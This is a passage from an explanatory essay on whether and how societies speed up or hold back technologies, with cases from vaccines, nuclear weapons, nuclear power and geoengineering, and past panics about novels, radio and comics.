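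Ley, Stucki and Woerter examined industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that 10% higher energy prices over the previous five years were associated with 3.4% more green inventions, almost exactly Popp's figure. Patents are an imperfect measure, since most have little commercial value and a patented machine may never be built. But three different sets of data show a similar pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that technology follows its own course. In an example that Acemoglu and colleagues take from earlier research, American manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, and made them more efficient after oil prices rose.

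### Buying speed

Governments can also speed up a technology. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. In May the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, make and deliver vaccines, with an initial budget of about $10 billion. US regulators authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

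Most of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. A company normally waits for the results of each trial before paying for the next, and builds a factory only when it knows the product works. Under Warp Speed, the government took on much of the financial risk of overlapping these steps. It paid companies to produce doses while the trials were still running, knowing it might have to throw them away. The trials remained large, with about 30,000 volunteers for Moderna's vaccine and more than 40,000 for Pfizer's.

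The two successful companies took different kinds of help. Moderna received about $955 million for development and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer declined federal research money but signed a $1.95 billion contract in July 2020 for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. They finished within days of each other. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests that a purchase guarantee can be enough for a large company that can pay for its own trials, while a small one may need money in advance.

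Warp Speed missed its target of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, the government had distributed about 50 million. Some of the other vaccines it paid for arrived much later or never reached Americans. The programme also relied on decades of earlier research into messenger RNA (genetic instructions for making a protein), which both successful vaccines use. The same $10 billion could not have bought the same result in 1990. Warp Speed accelerated the last steps of a technology that was nearly ready, which is easier than accelerating a discovery nobody has made.

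### Speeding up the defence

Governments can speed up some technologies while slowing others. Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it differential technological development. Sandberg's advice to speed up protective technologies and delay risky ones follows Bostrom's proposal.

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, and four co-authors developed the proposal in 2022. They distinguished between safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect people against it; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit in a less dangerous way. For a laboratory that studies viruses, better containment would be a safety technology, a rapid vaccine would be a defensive technology, and a method of studying the virus without growing it would be a substitute. Clean energy is also a substitute, so the subsidy that Acemoglu and colleagues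 recommend is a form of differential technological development, though they don't call it that.

Governments can have a defence ready in time by delaying the threat or by speeding up the defence. Suppose that in five years someone will be able to build a dangerous virus at home, but a vaccine against it is eight years away. Delaying the virus or speeding up the vaccine by three years would close the gap. Speeding up the vaccine does not deprive anyone of the useful things the same biology might provide. It also needs less agreement, because one country can pay for a vaccine alone, whereas a delay fails if any capable country ignores it.

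This approach requires someone to know in advance which technology is protective, and companies have an interest in describing their own products as defensive. A faster way of reading and writing genomes helps people design vaccines and may help others design viruses. When the same discovery serves both purposes, a funder can't speed up one without the other and has to rely on controls over use. The approach is most promising for technologies with little offensive value, such as ventilation that removes viruses from indoor air.

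### How fast is best?

A government that could set the pace of a technology would still have to weigh the harms of delay against the benefits. More than 90,000 Americans died of Covid-19 in January 2021, so a vaccine that arrived a month later would have come too late for many people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that regulating AI may well be prudent but could also prevent very rapid economic growth. The benefit of delay is that it gives people time to discover harms before they are widespread, invent remedies and pass laws.

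In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out that society learns about a technology both by scaling it up, because some effects appear only when many people use it, and by waiting, because others take time to show. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it in their model, but waiting delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

The regulator in this model faces a developer who is too willing to take risks, either because others suffer part of the harm or because the developer gains more than others do from success. The developer may also know more than the regulator, who can't tell how much more or how reckless the developer is. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that gives society the highest expected benefit in the worst case.

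One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows by then, and forbids the developer to go further. The limit can rise quickly after good news or stay where it is after bad news. The developer may stay below the limit without penalty.

Here is an invented example that is not from the paper. A company has bred a fast-growing fish that it can release into a few lakes or into every river. After that, it can't catch the fish again. There is a 75% chance that the fish is harmless, in which case it provides cheap food worth $10 million a year in the lakes or $40 million in the rivers. Otherwise it destroys other species, doing $5 million of damage a year in the lakes or $60 million in the rivers. Biologists will know whether the fish is harmless after watching it in tanks for a year.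 The company collects all the benefits but bears only a third of the damage.

| Plan for the two years | Expected gain to society | Expected gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers at once | $30m | $50m |
| Lakes first, then rivers if harmless | $35m | $36.7m |
| Nothing first, then rivers if harmless | $30m | $30m |

Releasing the fish into the rivers is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = $15 million a year to society, or $30 million over two years. Starting with the lakes is worth only $6.25 million in the first year but $28.75 million in the second, because by then the regulator can keep a destructive fish out of the rivers. The total is $35 million, but the company prefers to release the fish into the rivers immediately. A speed limit that allows only lakes in the first year, and rivers in the second if the fish proves harmless, gives society the larger amount.

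Caution is worthwhile here because releasing the fish into the rivers is irreversible. If the company could recapture the fish, releasing it there at once would be worth $45 million to society, more than any slower plan. The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. If biologists could learn only by watching the fish in lakes, waiting a year would teach them nothing, and that plan would be worth at most $15 million.

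Now suppose the company has secretly tested the fish and knows it is destructive. Releasing it into the lakes would cost the company about $1.7 million a year, so it releases none, although the limit allows it to. Society avoids $5 million of damage a year. The guarantee works because the developer is more willing to take risks than society is. If even the developer holds back, it does so for reasons that society shares, and if it wants to go faster, the limit prevents it. The regulator can therefore do no worse than if it had controlled the technology itself. It can't guarantee more than that, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

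A tax doesn't offer the same protection unless the regulator knows how much the developer would gain by rushing. In the example the company gains about $13.3 million by rushing, so a $15 million charge for using the rivers in the first year would deter it. A company that bore none of the damage would gain $22.5 million, so it would pay the charge and rush anyway, whereas the speed limit would stop it too.

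A regulator also has to be willing to keep to its own rule. If it had promised to confine the fish to the lakes for two years, it would want to break the promise as soon as the fish proved harmless. If it had instead offered the company $2 million a year for using its full allowance, the company would release the fish even if it knew the fish was destructive, because the payment exceeds its loss. A regulator that reconsidered would cancel the offer. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace. Any other rule with that guarantee must set the same limit and can differ only by rewarding the developer for scaling up, and the regulator would do better to drop the reward.

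The result doesn't show what the limit should be, and it rests on assumptions that are often false. The most important is that the regulator can enforce the limit. In the model, the penalty for exceeding it is infinite, so the developer never does. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor them. The model also has only one developer, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that each AI company can slow itself but not the others. A limit that covers only some developers may postpone a technology's benefits without postponing its harms.

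The model also leaves out developers who are too cautious. Before 2020, vaccine companies had little reason to build factories for products that might fail, and a speed limit would not have hurried them. Anyone applying the model must therefore first decide whether the developer is likely to move too fast or too slowly.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable view of speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a model of technologies that could destroy civilisation. They assume each level of technology carries a certain risk per year, so a society that stops at a dangerous level remains exposed for as long as it stays there. If the risk is 1% a year and it takes 50 years to develop a defence, the chance of catastrophe is about 39%. If it takes 25 years, the chance falls to about 22%. Faster growth also makes people richer, so they value an extra purchase less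 and their own survival more, and become willing to spend more on safety.

Whether this argument or the case for a speed limit applies depends on where the danger comes from. Waiting prolongs exposure to an existing danger that a new technology would end, but if the technology is the danger, waiting postpones it and may reveal it in time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase the total risk when policy is bad or when rapid change is hazardous in itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still gives the best guarantee when time allows people to develop remedies. The case for speed is weakest when remedies depend more on time than on money, because a richer society can pay more safety researchers but can't easily shorten a ten-year study of side effects.

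## Which technologies have been held back, and did the restraint last?

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes decided not to build a technology, or to stop using one they already had. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed such decisions in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and has put his working list at about 160 candidate cases. His survey includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas accepts almost any reason for a technology's delay or absence, including cost, infighting and lack of imagination, and he rates the strength of the restraint by his own judgement.

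AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of the harm to others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't qualify. The staff find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then study the promising ones. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists three candidates the staff have investigated (nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that infect volunteers) and about a dozen they haven't.

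We can't tell from either collection how often restraint works, because both were compiled by searching for successes. A list of 160 cases could come from 200 attempts or from 20,000. But even a few sound cases would refute the claim that nobody can hold back a technology that people want.

### Nuclear weapons

Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries at least explored the idea of nuclear weapons, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, though another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, so nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

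Nuclear restraint looks less impressive if we count only the countries that seriously tried to get the bomb. Of the 31 countries that explored the idea, 22 (71%) have no nuclear weapons today. Of the 17 that launched a programme, only eight (47%) have none, and the other nine got them and kept them.

Sweden came close to building nuclear weapons. Its military leaders wanted them in the 1950s to deter a Soviet attack, and by the late 1960s the country could have produced them within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). International Policy Digest describes opposition from the women's federation of the governing Social Democrats and from officers who feared that the bomb would consume the rest of the defence budget. The United States pressed Sweden to stop and, Wennstrom adds, promised it nuclear protection. After more than 20 years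 of work, Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968. The decision has lasted for almost sixty years and has become harder to reverse. Sweden sent its remaining plutonium to the United States in 2012, and Wennstrom notes that it has the expertise and the uranium but no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. The program started in 1974 and cost about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. In 1977 foreign governments discovered its test site and made it cancel a test, but the Nuclear Museum says work continued under a different state company. By 1989 South Africa had six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and inspectors confirmed it in 1993, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.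 De Klerk explained that the Cold War had ended and 50,000 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. So outside pressure stopped a test, but the government gave up the weapons only once it no longer saw a use for them.

Restraint can also be risky. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, then the world's third-largest stockpile, in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, according to HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had never had operational control of the weapons, and it is unclear whether it could have kept them working, but other governments have seen that the assurances did not prevent an invasion.

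During the Cold War, forecasters commonly expected 20 to 25 nuclear states within a few decades. Van der Meer (2011), in *Not That Bad*, suggests that many of them assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one. He gives much of the credit for the low number of nuclear states to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and limits on exports of nuclear materials, but concedes that cost and technical difficulty also mattered. The treaty can't have kept the number low by itself. Bunk, an American history website, compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, because France, China and several states with active nuclear programmes had not joined.

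None of this made the existing nuclear powers disarm. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). As a result, both countries may now deploy more weapons for the first time in over 35 years.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work until they could assess the danger. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke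 this moratorium.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier experiments required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside, and a few experiments were postponed. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into rules for the research it funded in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

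The pause did little to delay useful results. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for diabetics in 1982. The pause was short and its organizers meant it to end, so it is weak evidence that scientists would give up a field for good. It was also unusually easy to arrange, because only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no company was yet selling anything. The participants set aside biological weapons and the editing of human genes, where agreement would have been harder. Most of what they restricted is now routine, and when scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, they talked about newer dangers.

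### Nuclear power

France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors while Italy generates no nuclear power, a difference that physics alone can't explain. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes how several rich countries held nuclear power back.

American utilities wanted reactors, but in 1964 local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. The movement that grew from such protests never won a national ban, but federal regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at Vogtle in Georgia. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their government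 had closed all four plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut its last reactors in April 2023.

AI Impacts puts the direct cost to the United States at $16 billion a year. It starts from a price of $150 for a megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, of which construction accounts for 80%, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost, which would reduce the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. After comparing this and a lower estimate with the price of coal power, AI Impacts settles on a saving of $20. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, which is 800 million megawatt-hours, the saving would be

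800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. But if reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and about 2,000 lives. Coal's share of American electricity had already fallen to 20% by 2022, so the larger figures assume that reactors would replace all the remaining coal power.

The German figures are firmer because they describe nuclear plants that already existed. Economists cited by AI Impacts found that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in running costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents brought a benefit of $0.2 billion.

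Sources disagree about whether American reactors were held back or were simply a poor investment. Schlissel Technical Consulting's *Why New Reactors Are The Wrong Tools For Decarbonization* (2026) argues that building more reactors has never made them cheaper in the United States, and that even France's 56 similar reactors didn't get cheaper. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* argues that America has treated each reactor as a unique project, and that Vogtle's second new unit cost much less than its first. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, cites data in which costs fell normally until about 1970 and then rose, far more steeply in the United States than in France. Protest and regulation probably explain a good part of that difference, because the engineering was similar. But it doesn't follow that America could have matched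 South Korea, and the $16 billion figure is based on the assumption that it could have.

The restraint on nuclear power is now weakening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the American nuclear regulator. Critics fear this will expose the public to more radiation for the sake of powering AI, as the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues. Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same month, and Italy's government has drafted a law to allow new plants. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor. Where the restraint held, it lasted for decades, but later governments could reconsider it because the technology was still available abroad.

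### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' study of it, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, from avoiding most of the damage climate change would otherwise do. Side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests would cost at most about $100 billion.

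Those trillions in benefits would be spread over the whole world. AI Impacts thinks a single large country is the most likely to act, but that country would gain only about $10 billion a year after costs. This is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit, and a government might well give it up to avoid a quarrel with its neighbours.

Climate scientists did the most to hold back solar geoengineering. Until 2006 they kept up an informal taboo on it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published a paper that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Field experiments were harder to start. Most climate scientists still opposed the technology, public funders followed their lead, and environmental groups campaigned against individual tests. Harvard researchers wanted to release a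 small amount of material from a balloon, but the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, objected to a first flight in Sweden. The researchers called off the flight in 2021, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Korzekwa points out that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. The lack of research is better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, since the particles would act within months or years and the worst warming is still to come.

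The restraint on research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight has begun to weaken. A small American company, Make Sunsets, has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor tests, and a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Florida meanwhile banned the practice. Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet, but the restraint on research lasted only while nearly everyone in a small profession observed it.

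### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

To test a vaccine, researchers usually give it to thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a few dozen vaccinated volunteers and have an answer in about two months. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) traces the restrictions on this method to scandals such as the hepatitis experiments on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. In 1974 Congress required ethics boards to approve research on people. The paper argues that these boards are cautious because they get the blame if a volunteer dies and no credit if a vaccine arrives early.

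During the Covid-19 pandemic, an organisation called 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to be deliberately infected in challenge trials. The first Covid-19 challenge trial took place in Britain in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts estimates that faster challenge trials could have saved two months. This assumes researchers could have been ready by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials, which took four months. By one estimate, the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months. Two average months account for $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that, and for about 100,000 deaths. AI Impacts also compared the first year of the pandemic, when there was almost no vaccine, with the second, when about 10,000 fewer Americans died per month. That method gives only 20,000 lives for two months.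 The two estimates of lives differ by a factor of five, so they show little more than the rough size of the loss.

The two-month saving is doubtful. AI Impacts reports that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at best eight, because researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. If preparation had started when the genome was published in January 2020, it would have ended in September at the earliest, and a two-month trial would have finished in November, when the ordinary trials reported. To save any time, researchers would have had to prepare faster than they had managed before, or skip preparation and expose volunteers directly to sick people, which AI Impacts calls very speculative. A study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* gives a more optimistic estimate of one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5.76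 million years of life saved.

The restraint on human challenge trials was never complete, and it is fading. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, according to Korzekwa, and PharmaVoice reports that about 30 now start each year, though they are still only 2% of infectious disease studies. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* recounts their use in developing the malaria vaccine R21. *How deliberately giving people illnesses is supercharging medicine* describes a €20 million centre that the University of Antwerp has built for them, and a December 2025 magazine editorial was titled *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*. Ethics boards mostly limited who could run such trials, and how. For Covid-19, those limits may have amounted to a refusal, because a method that arrives a year late is of little use in a pandemic.

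### Restraint that failed or ended

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

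The convention has no inspectors. Sandberg contrasts it with the ban on chemical weapons, which has a fairly effective enforcement organisation, though states have broken that ban too. Inspection would be harder for biological weapons, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Still, the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not return to them when it suspected Soviet cheating. It could do without them because it had nuclear weapons. A country doesn't have to copy a rival's weapon if it can deter the rival in another way.

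In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Many scientists had agreed that it was too early to do this, and dozens of countries prohibited it. These restraints did not stop a determined researcher with ordinary laboratory equipment, but a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and nobody rushed to copy him. By 2025 investors were showing interest again. An American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing as a way of preventing inherited disease, and says it will not go ahead unless the method proves safe. In the same year, professional and industry groups for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. A funded company is a harder test of the restraint than He's experiment was, because it can look for a country that permits the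 work.

The American ban on supersonic flight lasted longer. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how people would react to the noise, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with it. In 1973 regulators prohibited civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land. Concorde flew supersonic only over the sea and retired in 2003. In January 2025 a Boom Supersonic test aircraft broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to replace the ban with a noise limit.

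The ban had the same flaw as the old rule on scrubbers. It prohibited a speed when the complaint was noise, so an airline could gain nothing over land from a quieter supersonic plane. Even without the ban, high fuel costs and fares would have kept supersonic airliners rare. The ban lasted 52 years partly because few businesses had much to gain by fighting it, and it became vulnerable once a company thought it could solve the noise problem.

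### Stopping something that nobody can build yet

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. The scientists warned that it might be very dangerous, because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules and could fail to detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves and had stopped.

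The scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria thought it would take at least ten years to make one. Nobody has done so as of 2026, and the restraint still depends on scientists' promises and funders' choices rather than on a treaty. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, so they avoid the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology is too entrenched to control. The difficulty of predicting harm early remains, because the evidence of danger comes from reasoning and from experiments on single molecules. Giving up mirror bacteria has also required little sacrifice so far. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the scientists did not ask them to stop.

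Governments acted this early in 1995, when they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg notes that the ban has wide support and that interest in such weapons appears low, although some countries have developed lasers that merely dazzle. But the danger from blinding lasers was easier to demonstrate than the danger from mirror bacteria, and armies had other ways of fighting.

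### Was it restraint, or did the technology not work?

Giving up a technology doesn't prove restraint if nobody could have built it or nobody wanted it. The 1977 treaty against weather warfare is a doubtful success for this reason. Americans had tried to make rain over Vietnam, but Sandberg describes the technique as limited and unreliable, and it still isn't useful to an army. Teller's enormous bomb raises the same doubt, since it is hard to think of a target that would have required it.

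Maas warns that when a government abandons a weapon, people looking back tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could. He concedes in Verfassungsblog that this is sometimes true, but finds that in other cases officials were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion.

Many of his examples involve no such decision. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the cars' heavy batteries, which soon ran flat, seem a more likely reason.

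Some of the most famous cases are the least certain. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* gives the usual account that the shoguns severely restricted guns after 1603 to protect the samurai, whose status depended on the sword. The historian David Howell has since shown that Japanese villagers kept guns in large numbers, mainly to drive wild animals off their crops. The shoguns controlled firearms but did not abolish them, and Japan, at peace for two centuries, had little reason to improve them. Sandberg has similar doubts about the Ottoman ban on printing, for which he finds little evidence, and about the Chinese bans on overseas trade.

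Korzekwa himself raises a related objection to the value that AI Impacts assigns to its cases. Society might have gained trillions from an earlier vaccine, but Pfizer would not have earned that much by supplying it. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The objection weakens the geoengineering case most and matters less for nuclear power, where American electricity producers and their customers could have shared in any saving.

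The best proof that a technology was workable and wanted is that somebody else built it, as happened with nuclear weapons, nuclear power and challenge trials. But in those cases the restraint was only local. Where the whole world has held back, as with mirror bacteria and large-scale geoengineering, we can't be sure what it gave up. The record therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a country can hold back a valuable technology than to the claim that the whole world can. Nuclear weapons come closest to an example of worldwide restraint on a technology that demonstrably works, since more than 180 countries do without them, though many of those countries could not have built them.

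Some cases may also have gone uncounted. A technology that nobody built leaves no product and few papers, and governments keep many abandoned weapons secret. South Africa destroyed some 12,000 documents about its bombs, according to South African History Online, and historians might still be arguing about whether the bombs existed if the government hadn't disclosed them in 1993. *Technologies in Decline* also describes an "innovation bias" in research, which has concentrated on how technologies rise and neglected how they fall. So the lists include some cases that don't belong and probably omit others that do, and we don't know which error is larger.

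### When restraint holds

Heninger argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading. Most of the innovation in an industry comes from one or a few places, which take a long time to build up. If regulation ruins one of them, its researchers don't simply reassemble abroad. But once a technology exists, other countries can copy a working design and already know it is worth having. He points out that countries building nuclear reactors today still rely on designs from before 1970, which suggests that American regulation may have slowed the technology everywhere.

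This is plausible, but there are exceptions. In 1996 the US Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but Sandberg notes that private investors and individual states paid for the work instead, so the field survived in America and elsewhere. Nuclear weapons are the opposite kind of exception. The basic science spread quickly, but the weapons spread slowly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and exporters could refuse to sell the equipment. Heninger's rule seems to hold best where the research is expensive and its practitioners need public approval. He accepts that most of the evidence covers about 50 years, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone could hold a technology back for centuries.

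Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, costly and visible, when few people want the product, and when the decision is made in one place. Researchers and companies are easier to deter than criminals because they work in the open and need money and a good reputation. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. Maas adds that restraint is easier when a technology needs many years of investment before it earns anything, which he thinks is largely not true of AI. The table lists the conditions that recur in the cases above.

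| Condition | Where it helped | What happened where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The work needs scarce materials or large, visible plants | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | He Jiankui edited embryos with ordinary laboratory equipment |
| Outsiders can check | South Africa's disarmament | The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for almost two decades |
| Few people stand to profit from it yet | Recombinant DNA in 1974, mirror bacteria | Investors have begun to fund embryo editing |
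| Those who could do the work think it wrong or too risky | Recombinant DNA, geoengineering before 2006 | Papers on geoengineering multiplied after Crutzen broke the taboo |
| Whoever can refuse gains little by agreeing | Ethics boards, reactor regulators | Elected governments that want cheap power have reopened the nuclear question |
| Something else meets the same need | American protection for Sweden, ordinary vaccine trials | Drug bans have failed to end production or use |

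## What happened in past panics about books, radio, comics and screens?

Public fear helped to close Italy's reactors, but that does not show the fear was justified. People who think the public usually worries too much about new technology tend to cite past alarms about media. Parents and doctors once warned about novels, radio serials and comic books, which hardly anyone now considers dangerous. Each alarm rested on its own claims and evidence, and they did not all end the same way.

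### Novels

Orben recounts that when novels became popular in the 18th century, critics warned of reading addiction and "reading mania", which they linked to reckless and immoral behaviour. Their most famous target was Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself over an unhappy love. Critics claimed that young readers were imitating him, and Leipzig banned the book in 1775. The critics could point to a handful of reported deaths, but nobody had compared the number of suicides before and after the book came out.

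Such warnings continued for a long time. The journalist Feifer (2018) quotes a doctor who in 1852 described a case as "incurably insane from reading novels". Feifer thinks the warnings were meant to limit women's access to the world. Novels kept selling, and teachers today are more likely to complain that children don't read them.

The critics of *Werther* were partly right, since people can imitate a suicide they read about. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page, and many newspapers now follow guidelines on how to report one. His finding supports careful reporting of suicides, but it gives little reason to fear novels.

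### Radio

Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and their children listened one to three hours a day. Parents could forbid a trip to the cinema, but the radio was already in the house. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out".

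In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The children who consumed the most were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well.

This doesn't show that the dramas caused the trouble. Children in quarrelsome homes may be nervous, sleep badly and spend their evenings listening to the radio, even if the radio has no effect on them. An addiction that more than half of children have is also hard to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm.

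No later study settled whether Preston was right. People stopped worrying about radio, and Orben remarks that many parents would now be delighted if their children listened to a radio play instead of looking at a phone.

### Comics

In the early 1950s American publishers sold nearly a billion comic books a year, and more than 90% of children read them. Adults read them too, and for two years Louisiana published its annual report as a comic. Teachers, librarians and juvenile court judges had been complaining about comics since the 1940s. The best-known critic was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children.

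In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), Wertham argued that crime comics corrupt children. The librarianship scholar Carol Tilley, writing for Boing Boing (2013), notes that he defined crime comics so broadly that *Superman* counted as one. He opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales to younger children. His evidence came from case studies of his patients. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the New York Times, and the National Education Association named it book of the year.

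A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics in 1954. That year publishers set up their own Comics Code, with strict rules on drug use, respect for authority and the punishment of criminals. According to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), the code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. The fund campaigns against censorship, so it has an interest in blaming the code. Tilley doesn't hold Wertham solely responsible for the industry's decline. Some publishers followed a version of the code until 2011. Teenage violence, which the campaign was supposed to reduce, remained a problem.

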